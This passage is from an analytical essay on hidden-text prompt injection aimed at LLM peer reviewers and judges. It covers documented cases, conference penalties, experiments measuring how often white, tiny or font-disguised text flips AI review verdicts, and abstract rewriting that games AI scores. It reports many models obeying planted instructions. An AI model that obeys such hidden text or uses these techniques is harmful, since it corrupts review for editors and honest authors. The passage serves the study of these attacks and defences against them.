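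Neither the journal's reviewers nor its production staff seem to have stopped the hidden text, and Arsel said that the final copyediting appeared to have failed. A reader in another field discovered it after publication. No public account establishes that a reviewer gave the manuscript to an LLM, so nobody has shown that the text helped the article get through review. If it did, the flipped verdict stood for only a few weeks.

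The known penalties are the loss of the article and some bad publicity. Jones got no reply from the university or the lead author, so any effect on the authors' jobs or funding is unknown.

Nick Brown, a visiting scholar at Linnaeus University in Sweden, made a second discovery the same month while searching Google Scholar for such prompts out of curiosity. In Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026), Brown describes finding one in a preprint by searching the PDF for a single common word. The instruction was in a figure, in tiny letters that matched the colour of the graph. Anyone who searched the preprint could have found it in seconds, but the journal version doesn't contain it.

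### The Connecticut filing of August 2026

The man who hid instructions in a Connecticut court filing was suing New York Bariatric Group. According to the law firm Harris Beach Murtha's account, *The First Documented Prompt Injection Attack Aimed at a U.S. Court* (2026), he filed two documents with hidden text on 24 July. The judge was reading the case on paper when he noticed odd stretches of white space, and on 31 July he ordered the plaintiff to explain them at a hearing on 4 August.

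The plaintiff hid more messages after this warning, including a link to a cartoon, and later called them a joke. On 6 August the judge took away his right to file electronically. He now has to bring every document to the clerk's office on paper, but his case continues. Harris Beach Murtha says he was sanctioned because he did it again after the warning, which suggests that a single attempt might have brought a lighter penalty.

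He said he had been auditing the court's use of AI. In an email to Koebler, he argued that if the court used no AI, the hidden instruction would never come to light. This assumes that *q* is zero when no machine reads the file. The court used no AI, but a person found the text within a week. The plaintiff therefore had no chance of a flip at the court and was still penalized, though the other side's lawyers might have given the filing to an AI tool.

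The white space may also weaken the claim that longer hidden text costs no more. Hidden text may still take up room on the page, and a longer passage takes up more. Length may therefore raise the chance of discovery, even though it doesn't harm the visible argument. No one has measured how strong this effect is. If it is strong, the attacker again has a reason to prefer a small change to a large one.

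### Penalties in the rules

The written penalties at conferences are heavier than the one in Connecticut. Gal and four co-authors summarise the 2026 policies of three large AI conferences. CVPR and ICLR both treat hidden instructions as collusion. CVPR also treats them as an ethics violation and can reject the paper without review, while ICLR holds both authors and reviewers responsible. ICML can reject all of an author's submissions, and those of the co-authors, when it finds this kind of abuse.

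Under a rule like ICML's, the penalty grows with the number of papers an author has under review. In the invented example, suppose the author has four other papers in the same conference, each worth 100 with an even chance of acceptance. Losing all four would raise the penalty from 500 to 700 and lower the break-even chance of discovery from 0.18 to about 0.13. Co-authors who knew nothing about the hidden text would bear part of the loss, and the author may ignore their share.

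### The cases nobody found

The known cases give examples of *S*, but we can't use them to estimate *q*, the chance of discovery, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been in total.

The number of hidden prompts people have discovered isn't enough to work out the chance of discovery, which also depends on how many were hidden. Suppose, to use invented figures again, that people have discovered 20 in some field. If authors hid 100 in total, the chance of discovery was 20%, and the average author in the example above would have lost by trying. If they hid 2,000, the chance was 1%, and the average author would have done very well.

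The discovered cases are probably not typical either. Each left something for an outsider to find, such as a public preprint, a published article or a strange gap on the page. Many conferences keep rejected submissions confidential, so outsiders can't search them. A careful author may also face a much lower risk than a careless one, in which case a single average for *q* would be wrong for both.

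The model that reads the document can also expose the hidden text. Techdirt, a technology news site, reported in August 2026 that lawyers had tried hidden text on several AI models, and that some quickly pointed it out while others didn't. When a model points out the text, the verdict is less likely to flip and the author is more likely to be caught. An author who doesn't know which model a reviewer uses can't tell whether this will happen.

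A conference could count hidden-text submissions better than outsiders can by scanning every paper it receives and publishing the total, although the total would leave out any that the detection tool missed. Until someone does this on a large scale, we can't tell whether hidden text is a poor risk that few people take or a worthwhile one that is rarely reported.

### Rewriting the abstract instead

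Authors can also try to influence an LLM judge with visible text. In June 2026, Gal and the same co-authors tested whether rewriting only a paper's abstract would raise the score an AI reviewer gave it.

The study used 100 papers: 40 rejected by ICLR 2025, 40 rejected by Agents4Science (a conference for research written by AI systems), and 20 accepted by the journal *Nature Communications*. The main results come from the 80 rejected papers, whose authors would have the most to gain from a flipped verdict. The abstract made up about 3.5% of the text.

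The researchers tried three ways of rewriting. One kept the meaning exactly, one produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and one exaggerated the paper's contribution. In each round, a language model wrote four new versions and an AI reviewer reviewed each one six times. The version with the highest average rating became the starting point for the next round if it beat the current one. Five rounds usually produced 20 versions and 120 reviews.

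GPT 5.4 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash served as both writer and reviewer. The researchers collected eight reviews of the original paper and eight of the altered one. They counted the alteration as a success if the average rating rose and the increase was statistically significant at the 5% level.

With the best of the three methods for each paper, the average rating rose for more than 60% of papers, and about 38% passed the stricter test. Among the successful papers, the mean rise on the ten-point scale was 1.31 with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. Scores for soundness and contribution rose more than scores for presentation, although the papers' experiments had not changed.

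The 38% is the share of papers whose scores rose reliably, not the share whose verdicts flipped. The best-of-three rule also helps the attacker a little, because with three attempts at a 5% test, up to 15% of papers could pass by chance. The observed rate is well above that, so most of the effect is probably real.

The results for the journal papers are weaker. The researchers tried only the new-abstract method on them, and it succeeded with 20% of papers when Gemini 3 Flash was the reviewer and 5% when GPT 5.4 Mini was. The 5% is one paper out of 20, as expected from chance. These papers were about twice as long, so the abstract was a smaller part of the text.

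The attack took about five minutes and $1 for a ten-page conference paper. It is unclear whether the $1 covers one method or all three, but even $3 would be trivial next to the value of an acceptance. For one paper on which the normal attack had failed, a budget about 17 times as large raised the rating by roughly another point, on top of an earlier gain of half a point.

Gal and co-authors say that the altered abstracts are difficult to distinguish from ordinary scientific editing. This is plausible, since language models now help with much ordinary editing, but the evidence is indirect. The researchers used an older language model to measure how predictable the wording was. Two of the methods made no obvious difference, and the new-abstract method made the wording slightly less predictable. Predictability measures fluency, but it doesn't show whether an experienced editor could pick out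 the abstracts written to influence an LLM judge.

*No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (Yang, Sha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect when the attacker can change more of the visible paper, including the list of contributions and the discussion of related work, while the scientific content stays fixed. According to the project's website, the score rose by at least one point in 75.1% of cases, with a mean gain of 1.21 out of 10. This study defines success differently from the abstract study, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

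Baumann, Pei and colleagues use an even simpler method in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026). They ask a language model to rewrite the paper once, without any trial queries, and find that this is enough to raise AI review scores. They call this paper laundering and note that it breaks no current conference policy. An author could even openly say that AI had improved the writing.

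The penalty for this visible route is therefore close to zero, whatever the chance of discovery. The route may have a small alteration cost of the old kind, because human reviewers also read the new abstract and exaggeration could annoy them.

It is also hard to say what would count as detecting an evasion. *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?* (Kousha and Thelwall, 2026) compared 99,245 articles submitted to Britain's national research assessment. Abstracts with stock novelty claims had higher average ChatGPT scores in all four main subject groups. The phrases may not have caused the higher scores, since papers that claim to be new may often be new. Even if they did, honest authors use the same phrases, so an editor could hardly treat them as proof of manipulation.

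Hidden text is less attractive when the author has a safe alternative. Suppose, with invented numbers, that rewriting the abstract has a 0.3 chance of flipping the verdict, costs 1 and carries no penalty. If a flip is again worth 100, rewriting earns the author 29 on average. Hidden text, in the earlier example, earns 89 − 500*q*, where *q* is the chance of discovery, so it is the better choice only if *q* is below 0.12. Between 0.12 and 0.18, hidden text is still better than doing nothing, but rewriting the abstract is better than either.

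### A new cost function or a failed premise

One can argue that the framework needs only a different cost function. Lowd and Meek define adversarial cost broadly, as the increased cost or decreased utility of using one input instead of another, and an expected penalty fits that definition. They chose the sum over changed features, a special case, because it was easy to analyse. Under the new condition, the attacker still compares a gain with a cost and leaves the document alone if the cost is higher. Even the low cost of hidden text fits one of the theory's results, that allowing a new kind of change cannot raise the minimum cost of evasion.

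The counterargument is that the model's predictions depended mostly on the sum, which gave larger alterations a higher cost than smaller ones and so linked the cost of evasion to the gap. Without the sum, the lowest-cost disguise is no longer a particular document that one could compute. The outcome now depends on *q* and *S*, which in turn depend on curious readers, conference rules and judges who work on paper. The 2004 model describes none of these. The theory also accepts any cost function, so it predicts very little until someone supplies the right one.

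The second argument is stronger for predicting costs. The rule for deciding whether to attack still holds, because it is little more than the claim that people avoid bad bets. The premise that cost grows with the size of the change fails for hidden text, at least if cost means damage to the document. A weaker form of the premise could hold if longer passages were easier to discover, or if worse papers needed more hidden text or had a smaller chance of a flipped verdict.

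## How often hidden text changes a verdict

Whether hidden text is worth using depends heavily on *p*, the chance that it flips the verdict and the flip stands. Since 2025, several groups have measured part of that chance. Their main results range from no effect to complete control of the verdict, sometimes for the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in what they counted and in how the judge behaved before the attack.

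### Rises in score

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Give a Positive Review Only*, randomly sampled 100 ICLR 2025 submissions. They put small white text at the bottom of the last page, extracted the text of each PDF, and had five judges rate every paper three times on a ten-point scale. The four hidden texts were real examples from Lin's collection. The table gives the average ratings for clean papers and for two of these texts. One is a request for both praise and acceptance, and the other is an outline of the whole review.

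| Judge | No hidden text | Praise and acceptance | Detailed outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.03 | 8.94 | 7.71 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 7.06 | 9.86 | 8.45 |
| GPT-5 | 5.73 | 5.93 | 6.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.38 | 7.84 | 7.19 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 6.07 | 9.61 | 9.05 |

Human reviewers had given the same papers 5.12 on average, so every judge was more generous than people even without an attack.

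The most effective hidden text for each judge raised DeepSeek-Chat's average score by 2.80 points and GPT-5's by 1.24. Zhou and colleagues also mention a rise of 1.60 for GPT-5, which doesn't match their scores. On DeepSeek-Chat, 96% of papers gained at least two points and 42% gained at least three. The text that worked best on the other four judges added only 0.20 to GPT-5's average, so a ranking of judges by resistance depends partly on which text the experimenter picks.

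Zhou and colleagues measured these changes in scores and didn't count how many verdicts flipped. On ICLR's scale a 6 means "borderline accept", the lowest favourable rating. DeepSeek-Chat already gave the average paper more than that, so much of its 2.80-point rise went to papers that would have passed anyway. GPT-5's average rose less but went from below 6 to above 6, so more of its verdicts may have flipped, though the averages alone can't show whether they did.

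DeepSeek-Chat's 9.86 is also far above any plausible threshold, whereas the 2004 model predicts that an altered input will only just pass.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a stronger attack, in which a model rewrote the hidden text up to three times after seeing the judge's review. This brought the ratings from Gemini, DeepSeek-Chat and GPT-OSS to between 9.7 and 10, but GPT-5's rating reached only 6.99, about the same as with the ready-made outline. These figures are somewhat too high because Zhou and colleagues recorded the best rating from each series of attempts. A judge's ratings vary from run to run, so even a useless text would gain a little this way.

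### Rises in acceptance

*When Reject Turns into Accept* (Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) tested how 15 hidden texts affected the review decisions of 13 models. Eight were open models, which anyone can download and run. These reviewed 200 documents: 125 papers that ICLR had rejected, 45 that it had accepted, and 30 blank conference templates. The other five were closed models, available only through their companies' services, and reviewed 50 documents, including 15 templates. Each model scored seven criteria from 0 to 5, and a total above 20 out of 35 counted as some form of acceptance.

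Sahoo and colleagues' headline result is 86.26%, for the open model Mistral Small. They call this a decision flip rate in their abstract but later define it as the rise in the share of documents that the judge accepted. That rise must be in percentage points, because some closed models show a rise of 2%, which is one document in 50. If 2% were a relative increase, the judge would have had to accept all 50 documents at first and then one more, which is impossible.

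A rise in acceptance is a net figure, so it can understate how many verdicts flipped. If hidden text moved 30 papers in 100 from reject to accept and 10 from accept to reject, acceptance would rise by only 20 points, although 40 verdicts had flipped. The distinction hardly matters for Mistral Small. Its acceptance rose by 86 points, so it must have accepted at most 14% of the documents to begin with, and at least 86% must have moved into acceptance. Some of those may have started in a "borderline" class between reject and accept.

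The 86-point increase is also the largest among 195 combinations of model and text. Mistral Small's acceptance rose by about 33 points on average across all 15 texts, and it fell with three of them.

None of the 15 hidden texts made GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5-mini accept more documents. Claude Haiku 4.5 never accepted more than one extra document, and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted up to six more, out of 46 usable reviews. Size explains little of the difference among the open models. The acceptance rate of Gemma 3, with 27 billion parameters, rose by up to 82 percentage points, while that of Qwen3, with 30 billion, changed by less than 4 points with 13 of the 15 texts.

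Hidden text can also raise a score without changing the verdict. In Sahoo and colleagues' tests, one text raised GPT-5-mini's average total by 1.84 points out of 35 but added no acceptances. The scores alone would have made the model look vulnerable.

### Judges that accept most papers anyway

Hidden text meant to win acceptance can change few verdicts when a judge already accepts nearly everything. In *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, Keuper (2025) had ten models review 1,000 papers from ICLR 2024 and told them that the conference accepts fewer than a quarter of submissions. The papers had either no added text, a short text praising the paper, or a short text criticising it. The table shows how many ratings were favourable (borderline accept or better) and how many were invalid, such as a 4 on a scale that has no 4.

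| Judge | Invalid ratings (%) | Favourable, nothing added (%) | Favourable, praise added (%) | Favourable, criticism added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Medium | 0 | 99 | 100 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 56 | 98 | 99 | 47 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 94 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0 | 94 | 99 | 0 |
| Ministral 8B | 7 | 89 | 90 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 85 | 100 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 54 | 100 | 0 |
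| Llama 3.1 70B | 56 | 14 | 17 | 13 |
| Qwen3 32B | 60 | 12 | 14 | 17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 70 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

In the human reviews, 43% of ratings were favourable. According to Keuper's abstract, acceptance without any attack is above 95% "in many models", but this is true of only two of the ten. Four more have rates between 85% and 94%. Most of these judges are biased towards acceptance, but less than the abstract suggests.

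The bias toward acceptance can hide how strongly the added text affects the verdict. Mistral Medium's acceptance rate was 99% without added text, so praise raised it by only one point. Criticism lowered it to zero. Measuring only the rise would make Mistral Medium look resistant, even though its verdict followed the added text almost every time.

Three judges barely reacted in either direction, and all three gave invalid ratings more than half the time. Keuper suggests that following instructions precisely may make a model easier to manipulate. The link isn't perfect, since Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also gave many invalid ratings, yet the critical text halved its acceptances. These three judges are still poor evidence of resistance, and a judge that can't keep to the rating scale would be of little use to a reviewer.

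The baseline also depends on which answers the experimenter allows. In *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection*, Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues (2026) gave 180 medical manuscripts to four chatbots and sorted every recommendation into accept or reject. Without hidden text, the chatbots accepted between 82% and 98% of the manuscripts. Half of the manuscripts had been published in good journals, but the chatbots accepted most of the unpublished half too.

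The baseline was the opposite in *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026, *JAMA Network Open*), where LLM judges accepted no manuscripts without hidden text and almost all of those with hidden instructions to accept. Yet one judge, Claude 3 Haiku, had scored the manuscripts without hidden text 4 out of 5. The judges could also recommend a minor revision, which an LLM will probably choose for a paper it rates highly but finds some faults in. The jump from 0% to nearly 100% may therefore include many moves from "minor revision" to "accept", a smaller change than from reject to accept.

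The *JAMA Network Open* result is also narrower than it sounds, because it rests on one urology paper. Choi and colleagues made four versions of it, one sound and three with planted flaws. Three small, older models reviewed each version 30 times per condition. The repeats show that the effect is reliable for this paper, but not how it varies across papers.

In the same study, the share of reviews that caught every planted flaw fell from 18.9% to 8.5% with hidden text in the file. For flaws in the methods section, it fell from 56.3% to 25.6%. This matters more than the acceptance rates because a human editor who ignored the recommendation and read only the comments would still get a worse review.

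### Text that asks for rejection

Because judges accept so many papers, some experimenters test hidden text that asks for rejection, which leaves more room to see an effect, even though no author wants that outcome for their own paper. Tomazini and colleagues always used hidden text that opposed the chatbot's first recommendation, and 84.4% of the recommendations changed. The rate was 100% for DeepSeek-V3, 97.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 82.8% for GPT-4 and 57.2% for Claude Opus 4. Claude Opus 4 spotted the hidden text in 19 manuscripts and refused to review them.

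Most of those changes went from accept to reject. Only 77 of the 720 trials began with a rejection, the case that matters to an author who hides text. The chatbots changed 58 of those 77 (75%) to accept.

| Chatbot | Initial rejections | Changed to accept |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27 | 25 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15 | 15 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32 | 15 |

DeepSeek-V3's perfect record for such authors is therefore based on three papers. Each chatbot also received each version only once, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

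In *Multilingual Hidden Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM-Based Academic Reviewing*, Theocharopoulos, Kulkarni and Magimai.-Doss (2025) hid a request for rejection and a low score at the bottom of the first page of 484 papers that ICML had accepted. The request was in English, Japanese, Chinese or Arabic. The judge was a Llama 3 model, which read only the first 6,000 characters of each paper.

| Language | Average change in score (out of 10) | Decision changed (%) | Harsher decision (%) | Accept to non-accept (% of all papers) |
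|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −6.16 | 99.6 | 99.2 | 52.5 |
| Japanese | −5.20 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 52.3 |
| Chinese | −4.20 | 98.3 | 88.0 | 51.9 |
| Arabic | −0.05 | 37.0 | 19.8 | 18.4 |

The last column understates how often the attack worked, because Theocharopoulos and colleagues divided by all 484 papers, including those that the judge hadn't accepted in the first place. The English text made 99.2% of decisions harsher and took six points off the average score, so nearly every paper that could lose an acceptance probably lost it.

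In the Arabic row, the hidden text had no measurable effect on scores, yet 37% of decisions changed, and nearly half of those changes were towards leniency. So a few extra words can change this judge's verdict even when it doesn't follow them. Counting every changed verdict as a success would credit the attack with those changes too. The model may follow Arabic instructions less reliably, as Theocharopoulos and colleagues suggest, but they tested only one machine translation on one model.

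### Different results for the same model

Results for GPT-5-mini can vary widely with the experimental set-up. A short text raised its acceptance rate from 54% to 100% in Keuper's experiment, but none of the 15 texts tested by Sahoo and colleagues got it to accept any additional documents.

Several differences could account for this. In the main test, Keuper placed the text directly before the extracted paper, so it came first in the model's input, rather than hiding it in a PDF. Sahoo and colleagues put theirs in the corner of the last page. They also instructed the judge to start by presuming rejection and to mark its own scores down, and they added up seven scores to reach the verdict. Keuper's judge gave a single overall rating, and raising it by one step could be enough for acceptance. Nobody has varied these conditions one at a time with GPT-5-mini, so it isn't clear which matters most.

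The position of the hidden text is a possible cause, but the evidence conflicts. Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference between the first page, a middle page and the last page for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Torrielli, Locci and colleagues (2026), in *How to get your paper accepted by an AI reviewer*, found that text near the beginning had more influence. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, found that text at the end had more influence on Gemini 3 Flash.

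The way the software reads the file has a clearer effect. Keuper tested this separately by hiding text in a PDF and checking whether several tools detected it. ChatGPT's website and a common text extractor detected both white text and tiny text. An OCR tool detected both when given the PDF itself, but not when given images of the pages. Gemini's website detected neither.

Torrielli and colleagues nevertheless report that Gemini followed hidden instructions in 86% of cases, compared with 78% for ChatGPT. They ran 5,600 trials on the two chatbots, using NeurIPS and ICLR papers from before November 2022. Google may have changed how Gemini reads files between the two studies, or the hiding methods may have differed. Tomazini and colleagues avoided the issue by uploading Word files, and Gemini 2.5 Flash changed its recommendation on nearly all of them.

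Tests on chat products generally have this problem because the company decides how the product reads a file and what standing instructions the model receives, and can change either without notice. Researchers who use a model's programming interface (API) usually extract the text and write the instructions themselves, so they know what the model was given. API tests are therefore easier to repeat and interpret, though chat products are closer to what a reviewer in a hurry would use.

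The figures of 78% and 86% also measure compliance with the hidden instruction, not verdict flips. A chatbot that would have praised a paper anyway can comply with a request for praise without changing its verdict, so the two percentages aren't comparable to the share of rejected papers that a judge went on to accept. Torrielli and colleagues do report that the text could reliably steer acceptance recommendations.

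### Models released in 2026

The benchmark by Li and colleagues has the widest range of recent judges. They gave 898 papers from NeurIPS 2022, ICLR 2023 and ICLR 2025 to 12 models, four of them from 2026. They hid a one-line instruction at the start of each paper, using a font that displays harmless words in its place. For each judge, they counted how many of the papers it rated below 8 without the instruction rose to 8 or more with it. The table gives the range across the three conferences for the four newest models and three older ones.

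| Judge | Released | Papers rated below 8 when clean (%) | Of those, raised to 8 or more (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 88–97 | 0.3–4.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | March 2026 | 99–100 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 14–48 | 63–71 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | March 2026 | 6–29 | 25–68 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 53–100 | 0–7.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | June 2025 | 14–47 | 65–71 |
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 28–70 | 26–94 |

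A model's resistance to hidden text seems to depend more on which company trained it than on its age. Hidden text changed the verdicts of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, released in 2026, about as often as those of Gemini 2.5 Flash, from a year earlier. OpenAI's models, however, became much more resistant between GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4. The benchmark includes mostly small, inexpensive models and only one or two from some companies, which limits this comparison.

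The judges that resisted the attack were also the strict ones. GPT-5.4-mini gave almost no paper an 8 even without hidden text, so its flip rate of zero could simply mean that the threshold was out of reach. GPT-5.4 raised its score by any amount for only 7% to 13% of the papers below 8, so no choice of threshold would give this attack a high flip rate against it.

The opposite problem affects the Gemini model, which rated only 14% of the ICLR 2025 papers below 8. The attack raised the ratings of 63% of those, which is under 9% of all the papers. The 63% is the relevant figure for an author whose paper the judge would reject, while the 9% is relevant to a conference that wants to know how many of its decisions could change if every author used the attack.

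Li and colleagues used the same blunt command on every judge. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, a similar command added 0.05 points to GPT-5's average, while the detailed outline added 1.24. The low rates for GPT-5.4 may therefore reflect that kind of command more than hidden text in general. When Li and colleagues tried other wordings on Gemini 3 Flash, the wording mattered more than the position or number of repetitions.

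Stronger models don't always resist better either. *Does AI Reviewer See the Full Picture?* (2026) reports an 80% attack success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most vulnerable judge in its test, and finds that larger models are often easier to manipulate because they follow instructions better. This agrees with Keuper's explanation but is hard to reconcile with the results for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, unless those models were trained specifically against injected commands, as Zhou and colleagues suspect of GPT-5. The ability to follow instructions and training to ignore injected ones probably have opposite effects on resistance, and the balance differs from one company to the next.

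Conference organisers have used the same weakness to catch AI-written reviews. For ICML 2026 they hid instructions in the submissions that told any AI reviewer to use two specific phrases. Most of the models they tried complied more than 80% of the time, according to Journal Metrics, a website on medical publishing. *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews*, in The Transmitter, reports that NeurIPS 2026 also hid prompts in papers. So LLMs that reviewers used in 2026 still followed some hidden text. But a model has less reason to refuse a harmless phrase than a demand for a good review, so these rates can't be applied to verdicts.

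Howard (2026), in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, found the same split between kinds of instruction in a small test from November 2026. Howard gave the AI assistants Claude and Codex an algebra quiz with hidden text in the PDF. Both noticed the text and ignored its odd requests to AI systems, but both also solved a sixth problem that appeared only in the hidden text. Howard ran each condition once per assistant, so the test can't show how often this happens. It suggests that an assistant may refuse an obvious command and still accept hidden text that looks like part of the job.

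Other attacks on automated judges can succeed much less often than hidden text aimed at paper reviewers. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (Li, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) compared judges on other tasks and found that direct commands got at most 6% of blocked harmful requests past any judge, including GPT-6 Astra. Models trained only for filtering weren't reliably safer. One added sentence made Llama Guard 3 miss 62% of the phishing emails it had caught before, compared with 0% to 28% for the LLM judges.

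In paper review, some judges on sale in 2026 ignore a plain hidden command nearly every time, while others sold in the same months follow it more often than not. The newest reviewer in the benchmark dates from May 2026, so the benchmark's results may not hold for models reviewers have adopted since.

### What a flip rate says about cost

A high flip rate puts an upper limit on the evasion cost, by the reasoning that Allagan and colleagues applied to phishing sites. If one ready-made text flips 70% of the papers that a judge would reject, the evasion cost for those papers is at most the effort of copying the text plus the risk of discovery.

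A low flip rate doesn't set a matching lower limit on the effort needed to flip a verdict, because it shows only that a particular text failed. Another text might have worked with the same effort. GPT-5 is the clearest case, since the command did nothing but the outline text, which was no harder for an author to copy, changed verdicts.

None of these experiments searched for the minimum cost camouflage, the lowest-cost alteration that would get each paper accepted. They either used the same few texts on every paper or repeatedly revised a text to maximize the score. The results therefore show whether the amount of hidden text used was enough, but not whether a paper with a larger gap needed more.

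The flip rate also isn't the *p* that an author should use when deciding whether to attack, partly because of the bias towards acceptance. In Keuper's test, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 94% of papers with nothing added and 100% with praise added. The text worked on every paper it could have helped, but an author who doesn't know how the paper would fare has only a 6% chance of gaining a flip. With GPT-5-mini the chance is 46%.

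With the same invented values as before (100 for acceptance, 1 for preparation and 500 for the penalty), the break-even chance of discovery is 1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 9% for GPT-5-mini. The more papers a judge accepts without hidden text, the less an author gains by adding it, even if it always works.

Hidden text can also work only if the reviewer uses an LLM. If 22.5% of reviewers used one, as in the ICML 2026 survey of reviewers under the ban, and all of them copied GPT-5-mini's verdict, *p* would fall from 46% to about 10%, and the break-even chance of discovery would fall from 9% to just under 2%. Both figures would be lower still if some of those reviewers used tools that read page images.

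A successful flip usually changes only one of several reviews. The ICLR 2024 papers in Keuper's sample had three or four initial reviews each. If one of four reviewers relied on DeepSeek-Chat and the hidden text added 2.80 points to that review's score, the paper's average would rise by 0.70. That is enough to get a borderline paper accepted, but not one that the other three reviewers had firmly rejected.

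## Whether a worse document is harder to push through

The 2004 model predicts that a document far below the threshold is harder to disguise than one just below it, and that attackers leave the worst documents alone. No experiment on LLM judges has measured this directly. The next best evidence comes from several experiments that show whether the same attack text works less often on worse documents.

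### Two models of a judge

The two models below are illustrations with invented numbers, and a real judge may fit neither.

In the additive model, hidden text raises a paper's score by a fixed amount, regardless of the paper's quality. If it adds one point, it flips the verdict on papers that fell short of acceptance by a point or less, and the others stay rejected. A spam filter that adds up word weights behaves this way.

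In the override model, the judge obeys an instruction to accept with probability *h* and otherwise judges the paper as usual. If *a* is the chance that the judge accepts the clean paper, the chance with the hidden text is

*a*′ = *h* + (1 − *h*)*a*

With *h* = 0.8, a paper with *a* = 0.4 ends at 0.88 and one with *a* = 0.01 ends at 0.80.

To apply the additive model to the same papers, suppose that each paper's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point and that the hidden text adds one point.

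| Clean chance of acceptance | Gap between average score and threshold | With hidden text, additive | With hidden text, override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 2.33 | 0.09 | 0.80 |

The models nearly agree about the borderline paper, so an experiment needs bad papers to tell them apart.

In the override model, hidden text also helps a worse paper more. It raises the chance of acceptance by *h*(1 − *a*), which is 0.48 for the borderline paper and 0.79 for the worst one. With the invented values used earlier (100 for acceptance, 1 for preparation, 500 for the penalty), hidden text stops being worthwhile at a 9% chance of discovery for the borderline paper and 16% for the worst one. Lemma 4.1 implies the opposite, that inputs far from the threshold aren't worth disguising.

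### Papers sorted by human rating and length

Zhou and colleagues sorted their 100 ICLR submissions into equal groups by human reviewers' ratings. They report that ratings from DeepSeek-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro approached 10 in every group, both with a ready-made hidden text and with one that a model had revised against the judge. This slightly overstates the result for Gemini, whose average with the ready-made text was 8.94. With GPT-5, the ready-made text had almost no effect, while the revised text raised ratings in every group, by a little over a point on average.

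Grouping the papers by length gave the same result. Hidden instructions to DeepSeek and Gemini worked at every length, though rewritten abstracts seemed to work less well in longer papers. If a judge weighed the hidden text against the rest of the paper, the hidden text would presumably have less effect in a longer paper.

The DeepSeek and Gemini results appear to fit the override model, but the ceiling of the scale could also have produced them. DeepSeek gave clean papers 7.06 on average, so adding a fixed four points would also have taken most of them to 10. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), GPT-4o gave two clean papers average ratings of 8.3 and 8, so a hidden request for praise had little room to raise them.

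The papers may also have been closer together than they looked, because the gap is a distance on the judge's own scale, which human ratings measure poorly. Human ratings correlated with clean AI ratings at 0.64 for GPT-5, 0.50 for DeepSeek and 0.48 for Gemini, so they account for about 41% of the variation in GPT-5's scores and only about a quarter in the other two models' scores. Each group therefore mixed papers with large and small gaps, which would flatten any trend.

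LLM judges also tend to bunch their scores. Zhu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *When Your Reviewer is an LLM*, had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers and found that most ratings fell between 5 and 8. Of 500 papers that ICLR had rejected, 479 got at least a 5. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the same pattern in judges of chatbot answers, which gave good answers high scores and bad answers only slightly lower ones. A paper that people consider hopeless may be one step below an LLM judge's threshold, in which case the experiment hardly tests large gaps.

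These objections weaken the case for an override in DeepSeek but don't eliminate it. When Zhou and colleagues removed most of the randomness from DeepSeek's answers, its scores for a set of 50 papers averaged exactly 10, the top score, so every paper must have received a 10. An additive model can match that only if the addition is large enough to close every gap in the set, and then the size of the gap makes no practical difference.

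GPT-5 looks more like the additive model. The ready-made text that worked best on GPT-5, the outline of a whole review, raised 61% of papers by at least one point but only 3% by three points or more. A paper three points below GPT-5's threshold would usually have stayed rejected.

Zhou and colleagues also print GPT-5's reasoning for two papers that it had rated 5 on average without hidden text. In one paper, the hidden text was a blunt command. GPT-5 called it untrustworthy and gave the paper a 5. In the other, the hidden text recommended acceptance and gave reasons. GPT-5 treated this as the user's wish, considered it alongside the paper's moderate novelty, and gave an 8. These are two chosen examples, and a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced the score, but in the second case GPT-5 seems to have weighed the hidden text as one consideration among others.

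### Jumps and small rises

An average rise of 0.4 points could mean that every paper gained 0.4, or that one paper in five gained two points and the rest gained nothing. The additive model predicts the first pattern and the override model the second, so the spread of the altered scores distinguishes the models better than their average does.

In the study by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-5-mini never gave a clean paper a 10. When hidden text asked for the top score, it gave 30% of papers a 10, and the older GPT-4o-mini did so for nearly 57%. Many of GPT-5-mini's 10s may have needed only a one-step increase, because about half of its clean ratings for the ICLR papers were 8s and the next score on ICLR's scale is 10. The 30% therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model follows the hidden instruction some of the time. Zhu and colleagues report one figure for all papers, so it is unclear whether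 bad papers were raised to a 10 as often as good ones.

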